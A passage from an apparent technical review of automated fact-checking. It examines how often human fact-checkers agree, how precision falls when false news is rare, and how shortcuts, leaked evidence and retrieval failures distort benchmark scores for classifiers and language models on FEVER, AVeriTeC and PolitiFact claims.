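With 80 per cent agreement, each is right on 90 per cent of claims if they are never wrong together, and on 80 per cent if they are wrong together on one claim in ten. Agreement therefore sets an upper limit on accuracy but no useful lower limit. But the objection does not show that w, the share of claims they get wrong together, is large, and Uscinski raises bias only as a possibility in the abstract.

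Fact-checkers read one another's work, so their verdicts are not fully independent. Snopes rated as unproven a claim that the rapper DMX had been vaccinated days before his heart attack. PolitiFact rated the claim false three days later and cited the Snopes article.

The two sides also studied different material. In *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics* (2015), Marietta, Barker and Bowser compared three fact-checking sites on climate change, racism and the national debt, and found substantial differences in both the questions the sites asked and the answers they gave. These are broad disputes, whereas Amazeen looked at whether organisations agreed when they checked the same claims. In *The promise and pitfalls of fact-checking in 2022* (2024), she still maintains that they do, while accepting that bad fact-checks exist and that separating facts from opinions can be hard.

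### Why arbitrary posts produce less agreement

Professionals agree less when they cannot choose what to check. In the study by Allen and colleagues, three professionals had to rate all 207 articles supplied by Facebook as true, misleading, false or "can't tell". All three gave the same answer for 49.3 per cent of the articles, two agreed for 42.0 per cent, and all three differed for 8.7 per cent. On average, any two of them therefore agreed on about 63 per cent of the articles. If mistakes were independent and fell evenly on the three wrong labels, a perfect system scored against one of these professionals would get about 79 per cent. The correlation between the professionals' accuracy ratings was also lower for political articles (0.56) than for others (0.69).

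The experts in *NewsBench* also agreed only moderately, with an alpha of 0.39, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their written reasons show that they mostly differed over how strict to be. For example, they could reasonably disagree about whether the evidence was enough to say that "most states" openly question the legitimacy of the UN Security Council's structure.

Published verdicts avoid many of these cases because fact-checking organisations can drop claims they cannot settle. They also prefer claims that sound wrong, and a claim that two organisations both check is likely to be prominent and have plenty of evidence available. Someone hired to rate a fixed list must also rate the vague and half-supported items. Labels taken from published verdicts are therefore probably more reliable than labels from hired raters, but a label ceiling estimated from them does not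 apply to the posts a moderation system would handle.

These difficult items also affect comparisons between systems. In the study by Allen and colleagues, crowds of laypeople had an AUC of at least 0.90 on articles where the professionals all agreed, and between 0.74 and 0.78 on the others. A developer could raise a system's score considerably, without changing the system, by leaving out the items on which experts disagree.

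### Precision when false news is rare

Even if every label is correct, a classifier's precision in use can be far below its precision in a test. Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, which is the share of true items that the classifier wrongly flags. Out of all items, it correctly flags a share rb and wrongly flags a share f(1 − b), so

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

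A classifier with a recall of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent has a precision of 95 per cent if half the items are false, as in many test sets (0.475 / (0.475 + 0.025)). If one item in a hundred is false, its precision falls to about 16 per cent (0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495)).

| One million posts, 1 per cent of them false | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
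| True | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 59,000 | 941,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier labels 95 per cent of these posts correctly, as it did in the balanced test, yet about five of every six posts it flags are true. Its developers would have to cut the false-positive rate from one true post in 20 to about one in 2,000 to bring precision back to 95 per cent without losing recall. AUC would not show the drop in precision, because it is the same at any base rate, but F1 would fall, as it did for Verma's linear classifier on new topics.

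Label errors also distort scores more when falsehoods are rare. Suppose that 1 per cent of the labels on these million posts are wrong, for true and false posts alike. The posts labelled false would then include 9,900 that are true and 9,900 that really are false. A perfect detector would flag only half of them, so its measured recall would be 50 per cent, even though its measured accuracy would be 99 per cent.

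### How common false news is

The share of false items varies widely with how the items were selected. Wack and Warren (2026) calculate in *Fact-check?* that 8 per cent of the claims checked by 39 professional organisations received a verdict of true. That share fell from 13 per cent in 2015–18 to 5 per cent in 2022–24. The low figure reflects what the organisations choose to check. At Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions, 73.7 per cent of verdicts were true.

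The same researchers collected posts on X that users had asked the platform's chatbot, Grok, to verify in early 2026. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 48.6 per cent false. Weighting the posts by likes barely changed the result. These ratings are a rough guide, since in another study Grok agreed with hired fact-checkers on about 58 per cent of posts, nearly as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

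Neither figure measures how much false news people see in an ordinary feed, because users ask about posts they doubt and professionals check claims that look suspicious. Popular articles are closer to what people read. Fact-checkers hired by Aslett and colleagues judged 24 per cent of one batch of 155 popular articles false or misleading, but the researchers had deliberately favoured low-quality sites when choosing them. In a 2024 review, *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*, Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad list the prevalence of misinformation on social media among the field's unsettled questions.

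Part of the dispute is about what counts as misinformation. Uscinski and colleagues found definitions ranging from "unambiguously false" content to content that is true but misleading or shows "evidence of manipulation". They argue that broad definitions let researchers apply the word to views they merely dislike. But a narrow definition can leave out accurate statements that give a false impression, such as true articles that people share to support misleading narratives.

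Of the posts that received an answer, Grok called 37.9 per cent false and gave a mixed verdict on another 20.0 per cent. The base rate of false posts is therefore 38 per cent if only plainly false posts count and 58 per cent if mixed ones count too. Counting the mixed posts as false would be too harsh in many cases, because another AI system, Perplexity, judged the central claim accurate in 100 of the 167 mixed cases it could resolve.

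The table shows how the classifier with 95 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false-positive rate would perform on several streams if those rates stayed the same. The transfer tests give little reason to expect that they would.

| Stream | Share counted as false (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Published professional fact-checks, everything not rated true | 92 | 99.5 |
| Posts that Grok called true or false | 48.6 | 94.7 |
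| Hypothetical feed, one post in 100 false | 1 | 16.1 |
| Hypothetical feed, one post in 1,000 false | 0.1 | 1.9 |

A platform cannot find the base rate just by counting the classifier's flags. In the million-post example, the classifier flags 5.9 per cent of posts when only 1 per cent are false. The platform could correct the count with the formula (share flagged − f) / (r − f), which gives 0.009 / 0.90, or 1 per cent. But the result is very sensitive to f, the false-positive rate. If the platform believed f was 5.5 per cent when it was actually 5, its estimate would be about 0.4 per cent, less than half the real figure.

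### Changing the threshold and withholding verdicts

When developers raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, the number of extra false posts they miss depends on how the scores overlap. Suppose that the suspicion scores of true and false posts form two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give the same classifier as before. In a million posts, of which 10,000 are false, three thresholds would give these results:

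| Threshold | False posts caught | False posts missed | True posts flagged | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,500 | 500 | 49,500 | 16 |
| Middle | 7,620 | 2,380 | 4,950 | 61 |
| High | 5,000 | 5,000 | 495 | 91 |

The best threshold depends on what happens to a flagged post. If a human reviews it, a wrong flag takes up the reviewer's time, and the low threshold may be worth using. If the platform deletes it automatically, the low threshold would remove 49,500 true posts. The high threshold makes fewer mistakes in total, about 5,500 compared with 50,000. But a system that never flagged anything would make only 10,000 mistakes, fewer than the low threshold, while catching no false posts, so the total number of errors is a poor way to choose a system for finding rare falsehoods.

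A system can also use two thresholds and give no verdict on posts that score between them. With the low and high thresholds from the table, it would flag 5,495 posts, pass 941,000 and leave 53,505 undecided. It would be wrong about 995 of the posts it decided, an accuracy of 99.9 per cent. But 4,500 of the 10,000 false posts would be undecided, and checking the 53,505 by hand would be an enormous job if each took several hours. An accuracy figure for a system that can abstain therefore means little without the share of posts it decided and the number of false ones it left undecided.

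Systems that retrieve evidence can also withhold a verdict because the evidence is inadequate. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a system in which a language model gives a verdict and reports how far the evidence covers the claim. A separate program then checks the verdict against fixed rules and replaces it with "not enough information" if it breaks one. For example, the program rejects "supported" unless the model reports that the evidence covers what the claim asserts, and it rejects a plain verdict when some passages support the claim and others contradict it. These rules prevent some wrong verdicts but can also discard right ones, and a benchmark that labels a claim "supported" would count "not enough information" as an error.

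## Experiments with systems that look up evidence

Text-only classifiers fail on new publishers and events partly because they rely only on wording. A system that retrieves evidence could avoid this problem, since a document that contradicts a claim is a reason to reject it no matter who made the claim or how they phrased it. But this works only if the system bases its verdicts on the evidence and useful evidence exists when someone makes the claim.

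### How FEVER works

In *FEVER* (2018), Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues released 185,445 claims for systems to check against Wikipedia. Annotators read sentences from the openings of about 50,000 popular pages and wrote short claims based on them. They then altered the claims, for example by negating them, swapping one name for another or making them more general. Other annotators, who had to ignore what they already knew, labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info", and recorded the sentences that justified a "supported" or "refuted" label. "Shakira is Canadian" gets "not enough info", although Wikipedia calls her a Colombian singer, because she could hold both nationalities.

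The researchers' own system finds the pages whose words best match the claim, picks the closest-matching sentences on those pages, and passes them with the claim to a neural network that chooses a label. A "supported" or "refuted" verdict counts as correct only if the system also returns a complete set of the sentences needed to justify it. According to *Coarse-to-Fine Memory Matching for Joint Retrieval and Classification* (2020), the official score considers at most five sentences per claim. The system scored 31.9 per cent with evidence required and 50.9 per cent on labels alone, so more than a third of its correct labels came without adequate evidence.

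Thorne and colleagues used a disjoint split, in which each Wikipedia page supplied claims to only one of the training, validation and test sets. This stopped systems from memorising facts about a subject, but it did not remove the annotators' habits of phrasing from the claims.

### Verdicts without evidence

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained BERT on FEVER's claims without the evidence. It labelled 61.7 per cent of the validation claims correctly, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing, and came within about 8 points of a leading system that used the evidence.

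The annotators' phrasing revealed many of the labels. When they turned a true claim into a false one, they often added a negation. Refuted claims contain 83 per cent of the occurrences of "did not" in the training claims and 90 per cent in the validation claims. Thorne and colleagues had tried to discourage simple negations by highlighting "not" in the annotators' software, but "failed to", "refused to" and "unable to" were just as revealing.

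To find these phrases, Schuster and colleagues calculated the local mutual information of each phrase w and label l:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log(p(l | w) / p(l))

Here p(w, l) is the share of all phrase occurrences in the dataset that are occurrences of w in claims labelled l. The logarithm is large if the label is much more common among claims containing w than in the dataset as a whole. A phrase therefore ranks high only if it is common and strongly tied to one label. The phrase "did not" ranked highest for the label "refuted".

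BERT might also have learned some of the answers from its general training text, which included Wikipedia. To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers trained a different network on claims alone, once with word representations learned from general text and once with random ones. Its accuracy was 57.3 per cent with the learned representations and 54.1 per cent with random ones, so the wording of the claims accounted for most of its success.

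They then built a balanced test set on which the claim alone is no help. For each of 239 pairs of a claim and its evidence, they wrote a second pair with the same label but a contrary fact. Combining the claims and evidence of both pairs gives four cases:

| | Evidence calls Tim Roth English | Evidence calls Tim Roth American |
|---|---|---|
| "Tim Roth is an English actor" | Supported | Refuted |
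| "Tim Roth is an American actor" | Refuted | Supported |

Every claim appears once with each label, so a program that ignores the evidence can do no better than guessing. Three programs that read both claim and evidence had scored between 81 and 86 per cent on FEVER's supported and refuted claims. On the new pairs they scored between 56 and 59 per cent, where guessing gives 50.

The programs had clearly relied on the wording of the claims, but the drop may overstate how much. Much of the new evidence is untrue, such as the sentence that calls Tim Roth American, so a program could also fail by relying on what it had learned from Wikipedia instead. On the original data, evidence helped. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa's accuracy on FEVER was 61.5 per cent with claims alone and 88.9 per cent with evidence. Without the "not enough info"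 claims, the figures were 79.1 and 92.2 per cent. On two datasets of real claims, MultiFC and Liar-Plus, RoBERTa did better without the accompanying text.

Changes to the training method solved only part of the problem. Schuster and colleagues gave more weight to training claims that broke the pattern, such as supported claims containing "did not", and BERT's accuracy on the new pairs rose from 58.3 to 61.6 per cent. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) trains a second program on claims alone and uses its predictions to steer the main program away from the same cues, which raised accuracy by 9.8 points. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) lists the resulting accuracy as 66.3 per cent, 18 points below the same program's score on ordinary FEVER claims.

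### False claims that nothing yet contradicts

FEVER also makes evidence easier to find than it usually is. Many of its false claims are altered versions of facts in Wikipedia, so the page that supplied the fact often contradicts the claim. In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) argue that many false claims in the real world have no direct counter-evidence until a fact-checker writes some.

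Glockner and colleagues' main example is the claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Credible outlets would probably have reported this if it were true, but since it was false, nobody had a reason to publish a statement that vaccine production would not kill sharks. PolitiFact refuted the claim by finding the false assumption behind it, which was that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks. An article about squalene helps refute the claim only if the checker knows that the claim depends on squalene. Glockner and colleagues call this a source guarantee, meaning assurance that the evidence is, or refers to, the claimant's reason for the claim, and argue that a system cannot get it from the claim's content alone.

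To see how often fact-checkers need it, they read PolitiFact and Snopes articles on 100 false claims. They set aside 25 that depended on things like manipulated images or scam web pages, and sorted the rest by the main way fact-checkers had refuted them.

| Main way of refuting the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Evidence against the reasoning or source behind the claim | 35 |
| Direct counter-evidence | 20 |
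| Showing that the claim came from satire or another unreliable source | 14 |
| Finding no trustworthy evidence for the claim | 5 |
| Expert statements alone | 1 |

In 49 of the 75 cases, the fact-checkers had to know where the claim came from. The number is uncertain because fact-checkers often combine methods, and the researchers had to choose one for each claim. The argument also applies less strongly to a system that can infer likely reasons for a claim and search for them. Such a system might search for squalene without being told to, though it would still have to establish that the claimant had relied on it.

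Once a fact-checker publishes an article about a false claim, there is direct evidence against the claim, and a dataset built later may include it. MultiFC pairs real claims with results from Google searches. Glockner and colleagues examined about 16,000 of its false claims and found signs of such leaked evidence for 69.7 per cent, because a search result came from a fact-checking site or contained a phrase such as "fake news reports". They then read the evidence for 100 claims that had passed this automatic check. The evidence for 32 of them still contained leaks, and only 5 had evidence against the claim and no leak.

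On PolitiFact claims, BERT was 59.3 per cent accurate when the evidence contained a detected leak and 25.9 per cent accurate otherwise. When it received the search results without the claim, its scores barely changed, to 59.2 and 23.0 per cent, so it could hardly have been comparing the claim with the evidence. Claims with leaks might have been easier for other reasons, but the researchers also found that leaks had an effect when they gave BERT leaked and unleaked evidence for the same claims.

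Glockner and colleagues acknowledge that finding an existing fact-check is useful when an old rumour returns. But if a system's accuracy depends on finding one, that accuracy is not evidence that the system can judge a claim nobody has checked.

### How far AVeriTeC answers the objection

Glockner and colleagues surveyed 16 datasets and found none that combined real-world false claims with evidence that was both sufficient and free of leaks. In *AVeriTeC* (2023), Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos tried to build such a dataset from 4,568 claims checked by 50 fact-checking organisations. One annotator rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, for example by naming the country in "we have 21 million unemployed". A second breaks the fact-checker's reasoning into questions and answers them from web pages published before the claim. A third sees only the questions and answers and gives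 a verdict. If the second and third annotators disagree on the verdict, new annotators repeat these steps, and the researchers discard the claim if the disagreement persists. The labels are "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The last label includes true claims that mislead by leaving out context.

A system gets credit for a correct verdict only if its evidence is similar enough to the annotators'. The evidence score is

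u = (1 / |Y|) × max Σ f(ŷ, y),

where Y is the set of question-and-answer pairs that the annotators wrote, and f measures how closely the wording of a system's pair ŷ matches an annotator's pair y. The sum runs over a one-to-one matching of the two sets, chosen to make the total as large as possible. If there are three reference pairs and their best matches score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, then u is 0.3, which is above the threshold of 0.25.

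Many human fact-checkers would fall short of this threshold. When a second group of annotators independently wrote questions and answers for 100 of the claims, their average score against the first group's was 0.22. The two groups had often used different sources to reach the same verdict, or phrased the same point differently.

AVeriTeC deals best with the problem of insufficient evidence, because someone who had not seen the fact-check had to reach the same verdict from the questions and answers. However, discarding claims on which annotators kept disagreeing may have removed some of the hardest to refute. The protection against leaks is only approximate, since Google sometimes gets a page's date wrong and annotators used the fact-check's date when they could not find the claim's. About 6 per cent of the answers in the validation set come from fact-checking sites, mostly because another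 organisation had already checked the same claim.

AVeriTeC does not provide a source guarantee. It names the claimant, and the paper argues that a system can ask questions to recover the claimant's reasons, but its own test suggests that this is difficult. For 20 validation claims, Google searches using the claim and questions written by a language model found useful evidence for 9. Searches using the annotators' questions found correct evidence for 16, but the annotators had read the fact-check, so they already knew what to ask.

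### Scores on AVeriTeC

The creators of AVeriTeC and their colleagues have since run competitions that score teams' systems on hidden claims. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2024 winner scored 63 per cent and the organisers' simple baseline scored 11 per cent.

Most teams searched a collection of documents that the organisers had prepared, with an average of 955 per claim. The organisers had built it by searching with the annotators' own questions and answers and adding the pages the annotators had cited. The right evidence was therefore in the collection, whereas an ordinary search may not find it. The collection also contained fact-checkers' articles about some of the claims. The organisers found this leak during the competition and later released a version without those articles. Papelo, a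 team that used Google instead, came fifth with a score of 48 per cent.

The winner scored 73 per cent on refuted claims and 64 per cent on supported ones, but only 12 per cent on claims without enough evidence and 19 per cent on those with conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. The two low scores had little effect on its total because about two-thirds of the claims were refuted. Another team stopped its system from using the two rare labels. A system used on new claims would need to recognise both situations, since evidence is often missing or mixed when a rumour first appears.

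The evidence score also proved unreliable. When members of the competing teams rated 278 sets of evidence by hand, their ratings barely correlated with it. One set scored high because its wording was similar to the annotators' evidence, even though its numbers contradicted that evidence. Submitting each question three times instead of once slightly raised the baseline's score. However, ranking the teams by human rating gave a similar order, so the score seems better at ranking systems than at judging individual answers.

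*ClaimCheck* (2025) compares systems on the 500 validation claims by the accuracy of their verdicts alone. Without evidence, GPT-4o was right 53.2 per cent of the time, while always answering "refuted" would score 61.0 per cent. InFact, which supplies GPT-4o with retrieved evidence, scored 72.4 per cent. HerO, which uses an open model with 70 billion parameters, scored 75.2 per cent. The paper's own system scored highest, at 76.4 per cent, with an open model of only 4 billion parameters. Retrieval and the steps around it substantially improved GPT-4o's accuracy, but even the best system was only about 15 points above always answering "refuted".

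Later competitions changed the task, so their scores do not show whether systems have improved since 2024. In 2025 teams could use only open models and had less than a minute per claim, according to *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025), and a language model scored their evidence instead of a word-matching method. The 2026 competition used claims that combine text with images. The winner scored 54.6 per cent and the baseline 11.4 per cent (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*). The organisers excluded fact-checking sites and pages published after the claim from the evidence they supplied. But the scoring was lenient, because a system could get full credit for its verdict after finding only one of three reference items. Refuted claims made up 78 per cent of the test set.

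### Nine models on four datasets

In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues compared nine models on AVeriTeC and three other datasets. SciFact has 1,409 claims that experts wrote about biomedical findings, to check against 5,183 research abstracts. ClimateCheck has 3,199 climate claims from social media to check against 394,269 abstracts, and ClimateFEVER has real climate claims to check against sentences from Wikipedia.

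Five of the models received no evidence: a random guesser, two logistic regressions and two fine-tuned transformers, one of them Longformer. Two Llama 3.1 language models ran both with and without retrieved evidence. The other two came from the 2025 AVeriTeC competition: AIC CTU, which won, and SANCTUARY, which the study describes as the runner-up. The table gives macro F1 for some of the models.

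| Model | Evidence | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Logistic regression (TF-IDF) | None | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Longformer | None | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Llama 70B | None | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Llama 70B | Retrieved | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| AIC CTU | Retrieved | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
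| SANCTUARY | Retrieved | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

SANCTUARY had the highest macro F1 on three datasets, but its score was 0.70 on SciFact and only 0.31 on ClimateCheck, which is no better than guessing. Poorer search results on ClimateCheck help explain the difference. The top five documents it retrieved included, on average, 65 per cent of the relevant abstracts on SciFact but only 12 per cent on ClimateCheck. Social media posts about climate use slang and hashtags and share few words with scientific abstracts.

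Logistic regression saw only the words of the claim, yet it beat every system that used evidence on ClimateCheck. This suggests that ClimateCheck contains shortcuts, so the result does not show that the model can check claims about climate. The model's macro F1 was 27 points above guessing on ClimateCheck, compared with 14 on AVeriTeC and 6 on SciFact.

The ranking of the two competition systems also depended on the measure. Under AVeriTeC's official scoring, which requires adequate evidence, AIC CTU scored 54 per cent on that dataset and SANCTUARY scored 22. On verdict accuracy alone, SANCTUARY scored 71 per cent and AIC CTU 61. A developer choosing between them would need to decide whether a correct verdict with poorly matched evidence is acceptable.

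Retrieved evidence sometimes made the Llama models less accurate. On ClimateCheck, it lowered the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model from 52.6 to 28.2 per cent and that of the 70-billion-parameter model from 53.9 to 34.5 per cent. On AVeriTeC, however, it raised the smaller model's accuracy by 21.6 percentage points and the larger model's by 6.8.

The ClimateCheck results call for some caution because the study's figures conflict. The study lists F1 for each label, and SANCTUARY's three scores on ClimateCheck average 0.51, not the reported 0.31. Llama 70B's scores with evidence average 0.50, which would mean that evidence helped it rather than hurt it. Using these averages, SANCTUARY's F1 would still be 0.19 lower on ClimateCheck than on SciFact, and it would still be behind logistic regression.

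When Usmanova and colleagues replaced the retrieved documents with evidence that annotators had selected (gold evidence), the Llama models' accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points across the four datasets. The researchers conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. That fits most of the results, but perhaps not those on ClimateCheck, where adding the gains of 14 and 15 points to the accuracies above gives about 42 and 50 per cent, still below the two models' accuracy with no evidence. On AVeriTeC, gold evidence also overstates what better searching could achieve, because the annotators who assembled it had read the fact-check.

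Stronger systems than these were available in 2026. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and the competition systems had to use open models, run on a graphics processor with at most 23 gigabytes of memory and finish each claim within a minute. The researchers therefore also ran a small test with a much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

| What Claude Opus 4.8 received | Correct on AVeriTeC (of 63) | Correct on ClimateCheck (of 55) |
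|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 51 | 38 |
| Claim and retrieved evidence | 24 | 33 |
| Same, with a second search on request | 30 | 31 |
| Claim and gold evidence | 55 | 39 |

The model gave 27 fewer correct answers on AVeriTeC when it had retrieved evidence. Its instructions may explain the drop, rather than belief in false documents. The Llama prompts printed in the study include an instruction to answer "not enough" when the evidence does not settle the claim. If Claude had similar instructions and the search returned irrelevant pages, "not enough" would follow the instructions but count as an error. The 51 correct answers without evidence are also hard to interpret, because the claims date from 2023 or earlier and the model's training data may have included the published fact-checks. A high score from the claim alone suggests that a small classifier is using shortcuts in the wording, but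 a large language model may reach that score through knowledge or contamination.

### When memory and evidence disagree

The evidence given to a language model can conflict with what it learned in training. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, tested how seven models respond to such conflicts. They first asked each model about thousands of claims without evidence, repeating each question, and counted the model as confident about a claim if it gave the same verdict every time. They then showed the model accurate evidence if that verdict was wrong and misleading evidence if it was right. GPT-4o produced the misleading evidence by changing names in the accurate evidence or reversing its meaning.

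The persistence rate is the share of right answers that a model keeps despite misleading evidence, and the correction rate is the share of wrong answers that it fixes after seeing accurate evidence. The researchers combine them as

margin = correction rate + persistence rate − 1.

A model that always followed the evidence would have a margin of 0, and so would one that always ignored it. A positive margin requires some ability to tell good evidence from bad. For claims on which the models were confident, the results for five of them give these margins:

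| Model | Right answers kept (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 71.7 | 40.8 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.6 | 29.8 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 24.7 | −0.35 |
| Llama3-8B | 30.0 | 30.8 | −0.39 |

GPT-4o-mini abandoned about 60 per cent of its confident right answers after reading misleading evidence, but corrected only 25 per cent of its confident wrong ones after reading accurate evidence. The misleading evidence may have been more forceful, because GPT-4o wrote it to contradict the original. Genuine evidence about real claims is often indirect, as Glockner and colleagues found.

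A model's accuracy from memory was a poor predictor of how well it resisted misleading evidence. Without evidence, Qwen3-32B judged 87.7 per cent of the claims correctly and DeepSeek-v3 64.2 per cent. After they were shown misleading evidence, their accuracy was almost equal, at 44.7 and 45.1 per cent.

Sun and colleagues also tested 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025 that the models had got wrong from memory. With accurate evidence, Llama3-8B corrected 95 per cent of the answers it had been confident about, while Phi-4 corrected only 24 per cent. Every claim in this test was true, so a model that agreed with whatever it read would get a perfect score, which makes Llama3-8B's result less impressive. Llama3-8B had also given up 70 per cent of its confident right answers when the evidence was misleading.

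As a remedy, the researchers propose asking the model five times with the evidence and five times without, and using its memory only if the answers without evidence are more consistent by a set amount. With this method, Qwen3-32B was right 69.1 per cent of the time when the evidence was accurate and 56.8 per cent when it was not. The method is less useful when a model is confidently mistaken, because it can give the same wrong answer every time. Using a larger model may help more. Among Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the largest had the best margin, at 0.50.

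## Tests of language models against published fact-checks

Unlike the older classifiers, a general language model doesn't need training on a labelled dataset, so it can avoid that dataset's shortcuts. A user can give GPT-4o a claim and a list of labels and ask for a verdict. But the model was probably trained on much of the web, including fact-checkers' articles. A correct answer may come from information about the subject, a memorized verdict, or general patterns in how false claims are worded.

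In *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023), Kellin Pelrine and colleagues reported that GPT-4 outperformed earlier methods in several settings. They also released LIAR-New, a set of PolitiFact statements from after GPT-4's main training cutoff, and marked whether each statement contained enough information to be judged. Saju, Bleier and colleagues later used the same criterion to filter a much larger dataset in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025). LIAR-New no longer protects against memorised verdicts, because newer models have training cutoffs well after its statements.

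ChatGPT matched PolitiFact's verdicts less often when it had more labels to choose from. In 2023 Emma Hoes and colleagues found that it matched about 70 per cent of some 12,000 verdicts when these were reduced to true and false. With PolitiFact's own six ratings, the match rate ranged from 10 per cent for True to 47 per cent for Mostly True.

### Fifteen models and six ratings

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of the six ratings in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They collected nearly all of PolitiFact's fact-checks from 2007 to October 2024 and scored 15 models on 6,137 of the claims. OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek released the models in 2024 and early 2025. Each model received a claim and the name of whoever made it, and could answer with one of the six ratings or "not enough information".

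The nine standard models, without search or special training in step-by-step reasoning, had macro F1 scores between 0.14 and 0.32. GPT-4o was right on 27 per cent of the claims. A program that always answered "False" would have been right on 31.5 per cent, though its macro F1 would have been only 0.08. Reasoning models scored 0.06 higher on average, and the best, OpenAI's o1, reached 0.38.

| Model and version | Macro F1, claim only | With web search | With PolitiFact summaries |
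|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, November 2024 (search version March 2025) | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 (search version March 2025) | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, January 2025 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| o1, December 2024 | 0.38 | Not tested | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.14 | Not tested | 0.38 |

The low scores don't mean the models had the facts wrong three times out of four. As on LIAR, a rating one step away from PolitiFact's counted as wrong, though professional fact-checkers often differ by one step too. The models also did not receive the date of the claim, which PolitiFact's rulings depend on. A claim that unemployment is at a record low may have been true in one year and false in another.

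A related problem is that the answers in other benchmarks go out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) searched for current answers to the time-sensitive questions in five older question-answering datasets. By July 2025, 24 to 64 per cent of the stored answers no longer matched. One dataset still gave China as the most populous country. GPT-4o mini would have been marked wrong for giving the current answer on 17 to 24 per cent of these questions. The figures are approximate because the search procedure was right about 90 per cent of the time.

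### Searching for an existing verdict

DeVerna and colleagues describe the gains from web search as moderate, but the effect varied greatly between companies. Search nearly tripled GPT-4o's macro F1 and slightly lowered the scores of both Gemini models. The Gemini models almost never cited a web page, which suggests that they made little use of search.

The search version of GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim in 46 per cent of its responses, and it often cited other fact-checking sites too. Because it often found a published verdict, its score of 0.76 is weak evidence of how well it would judge claims that nobody has checked. The leaked evidence in MultiFC creates a similar problem. Separate scores for responses with and without a link to PolitiFact's article would have helped to show how much the score depended on finding a verdict.

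The final condition made the published verdict even easier to find. The researchers had GPT-3.5 summarise 24,451 PolitiFact articles and added the official rating to the end of each summary. For each claim, a search program gave the model the three, six or nine summaries that matched it most closely. The top six included the summary of the article about that claim 98 per cent of the time. With the summaries, GPT-4o's macro F1 rose to 0.90, and its search version reached 0.92.

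DeVerna and colleagues conclude that language models are limited mainly by access to the right information, rather than by how they reason over it. Their experiment cannot establish that, because the summaries given to the models included the answer. A program that recognised the matching summary and copied its rating would have been right about 98 per cent of the time, whereas GPT-4o, given nine summaries, was right 86 per cent of the time. To test reasoning from good evidence, the researchers would have had to remove the ratings and any sentence that gave away the conclusion. A test of new claims would have required removing the matching article.

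A fact-checking organisation could still use a system with such a database to answer readers who ask about claims it has already checked. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, would be a poor choice for this because it scored only 0.38 even when given the ratings.

The choice of sources could affect whether people trust such a system. According to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary of the study, nearly 99 per cent of the sources that the search models cited had a "generally credible" rating from NewsGuard. The sources also leaned to the left, even when PolitiFact was excluded. The study could not establish whether this lean came from the models, their search engines or the range of reliable material available.

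### Accuracy before and after the training cutoff

If language models mostly repeat verdicts from their training data, they should be less accurate on claims made after that data ends. Saju and colleagues tested this with 61,514 claims in 30 languages, dating from 2007 to 2024. They asked five models to answer "true", "false" or "no verdict", and counted partly false and misleading claims as false.

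Three of the five models were more accurate on claims from after their cutoff than on older ones. GPT-3.5 scored 66.1 per cent on older claims and 79.8 per cent on claims after September 2021, and GPT-4o scored 72.6 per cent on older claims and 80.5 per cent on claims after October 2023. The smaller Llama 3.1 model scored 63.3 per cent on older claims and 68.6 per cent on newer ones, while the larger one scored about 55 per cent on both. The fifth model, Mixtral, has no published cutoff.

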